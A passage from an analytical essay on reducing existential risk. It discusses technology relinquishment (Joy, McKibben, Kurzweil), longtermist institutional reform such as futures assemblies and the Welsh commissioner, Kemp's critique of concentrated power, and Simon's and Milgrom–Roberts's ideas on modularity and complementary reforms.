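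He considered building defences but thought they would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. An artificial immune system against runaway nanorobots, for example, might attack living things. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

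Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so by developing them the United States would have created a threat to itself. This is a good example of a country giving up a weapon out of self-interest, but not of a ban that worked everywhere, because the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty that followed.

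Joy's proposal assumes that people can separate one field from another but cannot separate safe from dangerous work within a field. He thought nuclear technology had been "reasonably separable" into civil and military uses, and radioactivity made tests easy to detect. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide this way, and companies develop them to make money. This is why he wants broad limits, but it also makes them hard to enforce. Joy himself says that a ban is harder to check the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. He accepted that checking would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, and that companies would lose some of their secrets and everyone would lose some privacy.

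Broad limits can also do a lot of harm if the danger is slow to appear. Joy thought that the breakthrough needed to build machines that could assemble almost anything from molecules was likely within 20 years. By 2020 nobody had built one, but that year companies used tiny particles of fat to carry the active ingredient of new Covid-19 vaccines into human cells. A ban on all nanotechnology in 2000 might have prevented those vaccines, even though the danger had not yet appeared. Joy might not have wanted such a broad ban, but he did not say exactly where the limits should be.

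Kurzweil and Dertouzos both reject his proposal in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, but for different reasons. Michael Dertouzos, who ran a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people have been so bad at predicting where technologies lead that they should not abandon one based on reasoning alone. But if nobody can tell where a technology leads, we can't be confident that it is safe either.

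Dertouzos also thought that the proportion of people who use technology for evil stays about the same over time. Even if it does, the damage can grow if each murderer can kill more people, which Bostrom worries easily made weapons could allow.

### McKibben's "enough"

The environmentalist Bill McKibben argues in his 2003 book *Enough* that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology each threaten to take people past a point of no return. He would stop before that point and keep what people already have. According to *Germline Warfare*, a sympathetic review in The Nation, he would not take away antibiotics or computers, and he thinks existing methods and their steady improvement are enough to cure the sick and feed the hungry.

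McKibben's objection is mainly about meaning. He thinks accepting limits, especially death, gives human life its meaning, so he would object to engineered people even if they were healthy and safe. This makes his argument hard to settle in terms of existential catastrophe. McKibben thinks a world of engineered people would have lost its humanity for good, while Bostrom thinks a permanent refusal to develop further could itself be the catastrophe. In 2000, the geneticist Eric Lander proposed a complete ban on heritable changes to human genes, but one society could later repeal. The Nation reports that he wanted supporters of such changes to have to make their case first.

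McKibben's proposal assumes a recognisable line between present technology and what comes next. Research methods do not divide so clearly, since biologists were already making precise genetic changes in animals and had begun to do so in human stem cells. A particular use is easier to single out. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. The rules had failed to stop him, but the breach affected a few children and there was time to respond. If someone released a dangerous pathogen, there might not be enough time.

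McKibben argues that societies can refuse a technology, citing Ming China, which gave up its ocean-going fleet in the fifteenth century, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed guns. Reason's *Enough Already*, a hostile review, replies that rulers made these choices to protect their own power. Chinese emperors made it a capital offence to build a ship with more than two masts, and the samurai benefited when peasants had no guns. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, McKibben concedes that only authoritarian governments have come close to stopping progress.

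The refusals also failed to protect either country for ever. Foreign warships defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and an American fleet forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Both cases support Moen's point that those who keep a technology have an advantage.

McKibben's other example is the Amish, American religious communities that have for generations peacefully decided together which inventions to accept, and that keep telephones out of their homes. Reason takes this as evidence that everyone can choose separately, so no collective decision is necessary. That may be right for a technology that affects mainly its users, but rejecting a technology would not protect the Amish from a pandemic that began in a laboratory elsewhere.

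### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil shares Joy's fears about self-replicating technologies but thinks Joy would give up too much. He thinks banning nanotechnology makes little sense because it results from engineers in almost every industry making things smaller, rather than from a single project. He argues that a country that gave it up would ruin its economy, and that the least responsible people would continue the research in secret. This last objection is strongest for work that needs little equipment and weaker for work like chipmaking, since a chip factory would be hard to hide.

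Kurzweil would give up only particular designs. Nanotechnologists could agree not to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another rule would ban self-replicating devices that carry the code for their own replication. In what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle calls the "broadcast architecture", each device would have to get that code from a secure central server. A device that escaped and lost contact could not multiply, and the operators could stop all the others by no longer sending the code.

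This requires much less separation than Joy's proposal. Chemists and engineers could share nearly all their knowledge, and inspectors would look for one dangerous feature. But anyone who understood the design could put the code back into the device, and a ban that one person can break may not be enough to stop a device that copies itself. Kurzweil therefore also wants regulators, police surveillance and new defences. His call for new defences resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, which would speed up protective technologies.

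Kurzweil offers computer viruses as a hopeful precedent, since they copy themselves but cause damage worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expects people to respond much more vigorously to anything that could kill on a large scale. They probably would, but programmers learned to fight computer viruses by dealing with thousands of them, and nobody could learn that way from a pathogen that killed most of humanity.

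Kurzweil admits that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, because living things carry their own genetic code. He hopes engineers will replace DNA in cells with a system that needs outside instructions, but this would not affect natural viruses or the people who modify them. The broadcast architecture, the neatest example of fine-grained relinquishment, therefore does not work against engineered pandemics, which Ord considers far more dangerous than nuclear war. Regulators of biological research have to identify dangerous experiments by their purpose or likely result, and even the researchers may not foresee the result, as happened with the mousepox virus.

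## General institutional reform and the dispersal of power

A regulator who has to judge an experiment before anyone knows its result needs good advice, time to consider it, and superiors who will give something up today for a benefit they may never see. General institutional reform tries to supply these for all hazards at once by changing how a society makes decisions. Some reformers want to give future people a voice in government. Others want to spread power more widely, because they think a small group with too much power will endanger everyone else.

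### Bodies that would speak for the future

The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2020), trace political short-termism to three kinds of cause. Politicians may not know what a policy will do in fifty years. They may know but care more about themselves and the people around them. Or they may both know and care, but expect to lose the next election if they act. John and MacAskill propose four reforms to deal with these causes:

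| Proposal | What it would do | What it would correct |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes inside government | Report publicly on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies | Ignorance, and the habit of reacting only to vivid dangers |
| Futures assembly | Bring together 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens to advise on behalf of future generations | Polarisation, and pressure from elections, parties and donors |
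| Posterity impact statements | Make legislators publish the long-term effects of their proposals and plan to reduce any harm | Ignorance, and the habit of leaving costs to later governments |
| Upper house for the future | Pass or block laws, with a duty only to future generations | Future people's lack of political power |

They think governments could adopt everything except the upper house now. The United States has already tried something like the research institutes with its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Congress abolished the office even though a 1990 study found that 91 per cent of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

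Members of a futures assembly would serve for about two years, earn roughly a legislator's salary, and choose their own topics without needing votes or donations. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes a permanent assembly, set up in 2019, with a standing council and rotating panels. Governments could ignore a futures assembly's advice, but doing so would somewhat damage their reputation. Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly also had no binding power, yet its work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. But Irish voters already cared about abortion, while few people anywhere have strong views about rare catastrophes, so a government could probably ignore advice about those with much less damage to its reputation.

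A British bill on the wellbeing of future generations would have required public bodies to assess effects at least 25 years ahead, but it did not become law. John and MacAskill would set no time limit and would give distant effects full weight. They also suggest that legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the harm they expect a law to cause. A ministry that wants a project has an incentive to write a reassuring assessment, so the assessment's reliability would depend heavily on who checked it.

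The upper house is more speculative. Its members would mostly be citizens picked by lottery, with some experts, and they would pursue measurable long-term targets. Their pensions would depend on how well things turned out decades later. This could work for slow problems such as soil loss, whose results appear within a working lifetime, but it would do little about rare catastrophes. If members let the yearly risk of extinction double from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving the next 30 years would fall only from about 97 to 94 per cent, so careless members would very probably still collect a full pension.

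### Experiments with imaginary future people

A futures assembly can work only if ordinary people side with future generations when given that job. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested a similar idea in a Japanese laboratory in 2017. Groups of three, each representing a generation, played a game in turn. Each group could take a larger payment, which reduced what later groups could earn, or a smaller one, which did not. To use invented figures, a group might be offered $36 or $27. If it takes $27, the next group gets the same choice, but if it takes $36, the next group can choose only between $27 and $18.

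In groups where one member had the task of negotiating for future generations, 60 per cent of participants chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent in groups without such a member.

A later study in Bangladesh by Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo found that people in rural areas chose the sustainable option much more often than people in cities, so the 28 per cent figure does not hold for all populations. Other later studies had no spokesperson. Instead, every player first imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they would want from the present one, which also led to more sustainable choices. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and their priorities differed clearly from those of residents who spoke for the present.

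An effect of 32 percentage points is large for such a simple change. But many of these studies come from one network of researchers, and the game is much easier than real politics. The players gave up small sums, they knew exactly how much harm they would do to the next group, and no industry was paying anyone to persuade them.

### The Welsh commissioner

Wales has tested the idea in government. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long term, and since 2016 a Future Generations Commissioner has advised them and reviewed their work. The commissioner cannot veto decisions, but public bodies must publish a reply to the commissioner's recommendations and give reasons if they reject them.

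The best-known case is a proposed motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her opposition influenced the decision.

Official evaluations have found moderate progress. The Auditor General for Wales examined 44 public bodies and reported in 2020 that they were applying the law but needed to go further. In 2021 a committee of the Welsh parliament complained that short-term funding made it hard for public bodies to plan ahead. These evaluations looked at how public bodies behaved and had no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the law. They provide even less evidence about existential risk, since the Welsh government does not control Britain's armed forces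 or nuclear weapons.

### Strong opponents and weak bodies

A body that can only advise is likely to lose when it threatens a rich industry or an army, but governments have tended not to keep stronger ones. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill take this as a sign that bodies with vetoes or similar powers are still too partisan to survive an election. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) reports that most attempts to create such commissioners failed after a short time. Two countries are a small sample, but powerful people have more reason to abolish a body the more often it stops them from getting what they want.

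Climate policy suggests a partial solution to this, because an adviser seems to have more influence when the law sets a number that a court can check. *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (2023) argues that independent committees can make distant emissions targets more credible by shielding them from the electoral cycle. Britain's Climate Change Committee cannot veto anything either, but it advises on emissions limits that are legally binding. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero plan was unlawful because it did not properly explain how the government would meet those limits. In 2019, by contrast, a judge refused to let campaigners use the Welsh law to fight a school closure because its duties were too general.

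Emissions are easy to count, but no court could check whether a government had kept the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic below 0.01 per cent. A court could check whether every laboratory had a licence, but legislators would need to know which hazard they were regulating to write that rule. Advisory bodies are therefore more promising where the main obstacle is ignorance or neglect than where someone profits from the danger. John and MacAskill see the weaker bodies as preparation for stronger ones. This assumes that a society used to hearing advice about the future will later agree to be bound by it.

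### Good institutions as an all-purpose good

Schmidt and Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, compare good institutions to a strong immune system. A strong immune system, which they call an "all-purpose good", helps against any infection, while washing your hands or getting a flu shot helps against particular ones. A competent and trusted government can similarly respond to hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

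They argue that economic inequality weakens this protection and adds dangers of its own, through several routes:

1. Rich people and concentrated industries gain influence over the state. They seek favours for themselves, and the state invests less in public goods such as disaster preparedness.
2. People trust one another and their government less, which makes it harder to provide public goods or respond to a crisis.
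3. Politics becomes more polarised, which raises the risk of conflict and helps elect leaders who cooperate less with other countries. Conflict in turn makes arms races, deliberate attacks and accidents with weapons more likely.
4. Unequal rich countries emit more greenhouse gases, and a hotter world is likely to have more conflict over water and other scarce resources.
5. People become used to competition and personal responsibility, and care less about foreigners and future generations.

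The evidence varies in quality. One study found a correlation as high as 0.95 in some periods between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives. But any two things that rise steadily over the same decades will correlate strongly, and Schmidt and Juijn warn that polarisation may cause inequality or that something else may cause both. They also cite Matthew Kahn's finding that fewer people die in natural disasters in more equal countries, after controlling for national income. This finding seems more relevant, though natural disasters such as floods are very different from a global catastrophe.

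Schmidt and Juijn call their conclusion somewhat speculative and base it on the routes taken together. If four independent routes each had a 20 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one was real would be about 59 per cent. But these routes are not fully independent, since several depend on inequality damaging public institutions. Even if one is real, its effect on existential risk could be tiny.

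Rich donors pay for much of the work on existential risk, so one could argue that inequality makes the world safer. Schmidt and Juijn reply that a modest reduction in income inequality would leave plenty of big donors. They also doubt that the rich would use political power to benefit people in the distant future, because wanting a good return in ten years is quite different from caring about people who will live a thousand years from now.

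The comparison with an immune system leaves out the harm that capable institutions can do. The United States could build an atomic bomb in under four years because its government was good at organising science and industry. Competence helps with safety only if the people in charge want safety. Competence is also hard to judge in advance. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, notes that Britain was supposedly among the countries best prepared for a pandemic and then did worse than hoped against Covid-19. It also says that the value of broad improvements to political institutions is very hard to establish.

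### Kemp's account of concentrated power

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, thinks concentrated power both creates the dangers and weakens the response to them. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) prefers the word "Goliath" to "civilisation", and uses it to mean a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. These hierarchies include the state and the power of rich over poor, masters over slaves and men over women.

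According to Ted Trainer's review *Goliath's Curse* (Resilience, 2026), Kemp thinks Goliaths grow where rulers can seize resources such as stored grain, a few people can monopolise weapons, and people cannot easily move away. The rulers then take so much that they weaken the society they depend on. Penguin, the book's publisher, lists inequality, extractive institutions, corruption and over-expansion as the causes of past collapses.

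Kemp sees the same struggle for power behind modern hazards. Diplomats negotiated cuts of around 80 per cent in nuclear stockpiles in the 1980s, but countries now compete over drones and algorithms, and stockpiles are growing again. He therefore thinks it is useful but short-sighted to deal with each technology separately without addressing the causes of arms races.

His evidence includes a dataset of more than 300 states over 5,000 years. The states lasted 326 years on average, but empires of over a million square kilometres averaged only 155. One of his cases is Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi in the eleventh century, whose rulers had hundreds of people sacrificed. The city later lost half its population within fifty years and was empty just over a century after that.

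The averages are suggestive but do not show that domination destroys societies. A state can end because a neighbour conquers it, and Kemp himself says that most states did not end in societal collapse. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a computer simulation in which very large states also did not last longer than others. The largest simulated empires all collapsed from within, once too many elites competed for too few positions. However, the model assumes that states collapse this way, so it shows only that this explanation could fit the pattern.

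### Who loses when a state collapses

Kemp argues that historians have exaggerated how bad collapse was because the rich left most of the records. After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, a provincial governor claimed in his tomb inscription that people were so hungry that they ate their children. Archaeologists have found little evidence of mass starvation, but they have found that ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common.

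His modern example is Somalia, whose dictatorship fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths of mothers in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent, and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Most measures had also improved relative to neighbouring countries, though school enrolment and adult literacy got worse.

Neither case shows that collapse is safe. The Somali dictatorship had been exceptionally brutal, so almost any change might have looked like an improvement. A comparison ten years later also leaves out those who died in between, including the more than 200,000 people killed by the famine of 1991 and 1992. The missing records affect Kemp's argument too. As Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) points out, he knows that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in this period are absent from the historical record, so it is difficult to show either that they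 suffered or that they were better off.

Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse than past ones. There are about 10,000 nuclear warheads, and a virus can now spread by jet. Societies also depend on far more energy. An ice-age hunter-gatherer in Europe used about 4,000 calories a day, including fuel, while the average European now uses about 230,000. Past collapses hit cities harder than the countryside, and more than half of humanity now lives in cities. A family that left Cahokia could grow corn somewhere else, but billions of city-dwellers could not all go back to farming. Kemp also thinks there is now a single global Goliath, so a collapse today might leave no region unaffected. When Rome lost its western provinces, the Han empire in China had already given way to other states, and neither collapse threatened people in the Americas.

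So Kemp does not recommend collapse, even though he thinks many people gained from earlier collapses. Kaczynski also feared global competition, but he wanted to bring down industrial society.

### Whether Kemp wants reform or removal

The remedies Trainer quotes from the book are fairly conventional. Kemp would tax wealth, write off debts, and set a global minimum wage, perhaps at half each country's median wage. He would also break up monopolies in technology and the media, and put dangerous technologies and weapons under democratic control, which could mean halting their production. In a 2025 newspaper interview he went further, saying he would cap personal wealth at $10 million.

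Trainer calls the book's proposals "merely reformist" and asks how anyone could carry them out in a society that the rich already control. He thinks ending capitalism would require a limited collapse, after which people could live in small, self-sufficient communities. But he gives no reason why the collapse would stay limited, and nuclear weapons would still exist afterward.

Most of Kemp's measures are general institutional reforms, and a country that adopted them would still have markets, a government and factories. His aim is much larger. A society without domination would have ended concentrated power as a main structure, even if it did so gradually and through ordinary laws. How far a measure serves that aim depends heavily on its size. A fortune that earns 5 per cent a year and pays a 2 per cent wealth tax still grows by almost 3 per cent, so the tax would raise money without breaking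 up the largest fortunes. A $10 million cap on personal wealth would transfer control of most large companies within a few years.

### Democratic control of risk policy

Kemp had already applied this argument to the study of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp complain that a few billionaires pay for much of the field. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given about $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

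They also object that the field's most influential writers hold unusual moral views. These writers tend to want as much total wellbeing as possible over the whole future, including the wellbeing of beings more advanced than humans. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge actions by their results.

The practical worry is what Cremer and Kemp call response risk, the danger that a remedy itself creates. If a small group with similar values chooses the remedy, nobody may notice what the group has overlooked. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of researchers, and want the public to deliberate on which risks are worth taking, since it has to live with the results.

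Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral view can still be right. Citizens can also be wrong about facts, such as how often viruses escape from laboratories. One could ask experts to estimate a risk and citizens to decide whether it is acceptable. A citizens' panel might hear, for example, that an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic but could bring a vaccine forward by two years. Cremer and Kemp would probably reply that experts build their values into the estimates, for instance when they decide what counts as a catastrophe. That is a good reason to let panels question the experts, but estimating a risk is still a different task from deciding whether to accept it.

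Democratic control would also leave decisions with present voters, who may neglect future people. A futures assembly might help because its members would represent the public but have a duty to future people.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, since a public debate about how to make a virus more dangerous would itself be dangerous. Citizens could still set general rules, and a small panel could hear secret evidence, though the necessary security checks would make it less representative. Democratic control also does not guarantee caution. For more than seventy years, British and American voters have elected governments that kept nuclear weapons.

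### Reforms that add up to a different structure

A reformer who expects strong resistance can choose changes that make later changes easier. The French philosopher André Gorz developed this idea in *Strategy for Labor* (1964). He called a reform "reformist" if it asks only for what the existing system can easily provide. A non-reformist reform starts from what people need and changes who holds power, so that those people are better able to demand further reforms.

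Gorz's example was a programme to build 500,000 homes a year, which the state could carry out in two ways. It could pay private builders, whose profits would grow and whose influence might grow too. Or it could take over the land and build the same number of homes as a public service, in which case private owners would lose control of part of the economy.

In biosecurity, a government could similarly pay a drug company to hold spare vaccine capacity, or it could set up a public manufacturer and give laboratory workers the right to stop unsafe experiments. By Gorz's standard, cancelling debts once looks less radical than it sounds, because the same lenders could immediately start lending again. John and MacAskill's upper house would be a non-reformist reform, since it would give future people's representatives a permanent veto.

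Gorz's distinction is useful for planning but difficult to apply in advance. A public manufacturer might become a model for other industries, or a later government might sell it. A reform can also placate people so that they stop asking for more.

Erik Olin Wright's strategy of "eroding" capitalism depends less on any single reform. Like Venkatesh, Wright regarded every real economy as a mixture of economic forms, which he compared to the many species in a lake. People could introduce new forms, such as cooperatives and free online encyclopedias, while governments protected them and restrained capitalist firms. A basic income, for example, would let people start a cooperative without risking poverty. Over time, the new forms might displace capitalism from its dominant position without anyone having to overthrow it.

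Building alternatives gradually avoids much of the danger of a sudden change and lets people drop experiments that fail, but it is slow. If non-capitalist production made up 20 per cent of an economy and its share grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 46 years to reach half. Owners of capitalist firms would have that time to resist, though they may not bother while the alternatives are small. Wikipedia replaced commercial encyclopedias without a political fight because few powerful people depended on selling them, whereas oil companies and weapons manufacturers have much more to lose.

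Even a successful erosion of capitalism might barely change existential risk, because worker-owned companies would still compete. Dangerous research would become safer only if the new owners had to answer to the people outside the company who could die if something went wrong.

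## How far societies and technologies are modular

A cooperative could take over a biotechnology company without changing how dangerous its laboratories are, and a government could tighten the safety code without changing who owns the company. The case for targeted reform depends on the parts of society being fairly separate in this way. People who want to remove a large structure usually think the parts are closely connected, as Kaczynski did about technology.

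Parts of a society or technology can be separate in daily operation, so that each works largely independently of the others; in causing risk, so that a failure in one does not spread; or under reform, so that people can improve one and leave the rest alone. These properties do not always go together. A virology laboratory and a fishing port on another continent have almost nothing to do with each other from day to day, but a virus from the laboratory could close the port within weeks. Conversely, refineries and car makers had designed around leaded petrol for decades, yet governments removed it country by country, ending with Algeria in 2021, and people went on driving.

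### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) gave the best-known reason to expect modularity. He argued that complex systems usually consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, because systems built this way form much faster than others. He illustrated this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus.

Tempus and Hora each make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the unfinished assembly he is working on.

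Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. The chance of completing an assembly without interruption is then:

- Tempus, 1,000 parts: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004
- Hora, 10 parts: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

By Simon's figures, Tempus completes about 44 of every million assemblies he starts, and Hora completes nine of every ten. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but he loses only about five parts to an interruption, while Tempus loses about 100. Simon multiplied these ratios (1/111 × 20 × 20,000) and concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

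The correct ratio is closer to 2,000. Simon compared the work each man loses when the phone rings, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts. If we count every part added, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170. The correction hardly matters, since Tempus goes out of business either way, and Simon did not take the number seriously when he applied the story to biological evolution.

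Simon also applied it to empires, though he admitted this was rather fanciful. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke into some of the large states he had assembled it from. If that is a general pattern, what remains after people remove a large structure depends on whether the smaller units can stand alone. A province with its own farms, courts and tax collectors probably can, but a modern city that imports its food and power may fall apart like one of Tempus's unfinished watches.

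The story gives a reason to expect modular systems to be common, but it doesn't show whether a particular society is modular. Hora chose his design for its stability, whereas much of the modern economy grew because people profited from connecting things, and they had little reason to ask what would happen if the connections failed.

### Strong links and weak links

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly and the parts interact weakly, but not negligibly, with one another. His example is a well-insulated building divided by thick walls into rooms, each of which is divided by thin partitions into cubicles. The invented figures below show how far one cubicle's temperature moves towards another's in an hour, as a fraction of the difference between them.

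| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **A2** | 0.2 | – | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **B1** | 0.001 | 0.001 | – | 0.2 |
| **B2** | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | – |

If all four cubicles start at different temperatures, after ten hours less than 1 per cent of the difference between A1 and A2 remains, but about 96 per cent of the difference between the two rooms' averages does. For the first day, someone could study room A as if room B did not exist. After six weeks, less than 2 per cent of the difference between the rooms is left, so anyone who wanted to keep room A warm for a year could not ignore room B.

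Simon stated this as two general results. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so one thermometer per room is enough.

He thought most social systems were nearly decomposable. Employees deal mainly with people in their own department, and the price of a product depends mainly on a few other prices and on general conditions such as inflation. He made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most industries. He admitted that only a tiny share of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thought such systems were common in nature.

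This favours targeted reform, at least at first. A new safety code for laboratories can work for some years whatever is happening in banking or farming, but slow pressures can still weaken it. If competition for grants removes 1 per cent of the code's remaining effect each year, few people will notice after five years, but about 40 per cent will have gone after fifty.

Near-decomposability offers less reassurance about hazards that copy themselves. Heat weakens as it spreads through a wall, but a virus can multiply after it crosses a border. Suppose one person in 100,000 travels from one country to another each day. If a million people in the first country are infected and travel as usual, even this weak link brings ten infected travellers a day. Simon identified the parts of a society by how much they interact, which helps explain its daily operation, but for a self-copying hazard it matters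 more whether the parts are linked at all.

### Reforms that work only together

Another of Simon's examples shows why reform is harder when parts are not separate. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations at random will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, he can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Popper's advice to test small changes works well in a society where people can similarly tell whether each change is right before they have made the others.

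The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the opposite case, in which the value of one change depends on another. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of one increases the return to doing more of the others. For two reforms, A and B, with *f* measuring how well a society does, strict complementarity means:

*f*(A and B) − *f*(B) > *f*(A) − *f*(neither)

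So A adds more when B is already in place. This is true of the first column of invented scores in the table but not the second.

| Reforms in place | Complementary | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 8 | 12 |
| B only | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 14 | 14 |

In the complementary case, A raises the score by 6 points if B is in place and lowers it by 2 if B is not. A government that tries one reform at a time, and keeps it only if the score rises, will try A, see the score fall to 8, and withdraw it. The same happens with B, so the government stays at 10 even though adopting both would raise the score to 14. In the additive case, each reform adds 2 points with or without the other, so the government can reach 14 by adopting them one at a time, in either order.

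People who reject piecemeal reform need to show more than that reforms are complements, though. Suppose the starting score is 10, either reform alone raises it to 11, and both together raise it to 14. The reforms are complements, because A adds 1 point alone and 3 points alongside B. But each step is still an improvement, so a cautious government would reach 14. The trap exists only if the first step makes things worse, or appears to.

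Many safeguards are partial substitutes, because each removes less risk once another is working. In the earlier defence-in-depth example, halving prevention failures removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, but also halving response failures removes only another 0.025. A government can therefore add such safeguards in any order and gain something each time. Safeguards are more likely to be complements where people can avoid a rule by moving the dangerous activity, as when one country restricts research and its neighbours do not.

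Milgrom and Roberts had in mind Japanese firms in the decades after 1945. Large companies promised permanent employment, which made it worthwhile to train workers in several skills and organise them in teams. When demand was weak, a company could keep its promise by taking work back from outside suppliers, so it mattered that smaller firms made no such promise. Shareholders had little power over managers, but a company's main bank could step in, as Sumitomo Bank did when it replaced the head of Mazda. Milgrom and Roberts called the elements of this system "indecomposably linked" and argued that foreign companies often failed when they copied only one or two of them.

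Milgrom and Roberts acknowledged that the strength of these links was an empirical question. They also predicted that changes in finance and an ageing population might force Japan to change the whole system. Since then, Japanese companies have sold many of the shares they held in one another, and foreign investors have bought more, but many large firms still offer long-term employment to their core staff. The elements were probably easier to separate than Milgrom and Roberts thought.

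In a passage quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (2012), Milgrom and Roberts suggest that "centrally directed change may be important" where complementarities are strong and widespread. But whoever directs the change has to know in advance that both reforms together will score 14 and not 4, and Popper and Lindblom thought planners lacked that kind of knowledge. A partial solution is to try the whole package in one city or province, which works for a school system but not for a treaty that needs every nuclear power to join.

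### When removing one fault makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory of the second best, a general result about faults that interact. According to this theory, if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even where it is possible.

Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods that consumers value equally. Taxing none of them would be best, but the government cannot remove a 10 per cent tax on the first. Abolishing a tax of up to 9.6 per cent on the second good then leaves people worse off, even though it seems to bring the economy closer to the ideal. The best rate for the second good is about 4.6 per cent, because people buy too much of it in place of the first good when it is untaxed, and a moderate tax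 partly corrects this.

The same can happen with dangerous research. Complete openness is part of the ideal, and scientists should probably publish everything if nobody wants to misuse biology. But if a few people do, and no government can find them all, complete openness may be worse than some secrecy.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to defend simple rules. He argued that if a government does not know whether the best tax is above or below the ideal rate, it is as likely to err in one direction as the other, so it should apply the ideal rate. Lipsey replies that real governments start with many faults in their policies. By Ng's reasoning, they should then leave every policy as it is. Lipsey also rejects that conclusion. He thinks the effect of a policy depends on its context, so a government has to study the particular market and its links to others.

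This counts against applying a rule to one industry without considering related industries. But it does not support replacing everything, because Lipsey thinks the ideal is always out of reach. A new system would have its own faults, and its designers would have to work out how those faults interact from much less experience.

Philosophers disagree about how far the theory of second best applies beyond economics. Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues against confining it to practical questions about policy. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it proves less than people often claim, because it applies only to quantities that trade off against one another and whose values are not separable. In *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an economist argues that the theory is useful for blackboard demonstrations but not for real public issues. That goes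 too far, since tax officials have to consider substitutes, but Schwarz's point seems right. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that interactions can make a simple reform fail, but anyone applying the theory to a particular case still has to show that they do.

### Partial reform in planned economies

Interactions may have defeated a reform in the late Soviet economy. In *The Transition to a Market Economy*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) model a government that lets producers choose their customers and lets private firms pay any price, but still makes state firms buy at the low official price.

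Suppose a state sawmill supplies timber to a factory that makes railway wagons. The factory could turn each load into goods worth 30 roubles, but the law forbids it to pay more than 10. A private workshop can make furniture worth only 15 roubles from the same load, but it is allowed to offer 12. Once the sawmill is free to choose its buyer, it sells to the workshop, and each load produces 15 roubles' worth of goods instead of 30. This partial reform is worse than both the old plan, under which officials would have made the sawmill supply the factory, and a complete reform, under which the factory could have outbid the workshop.

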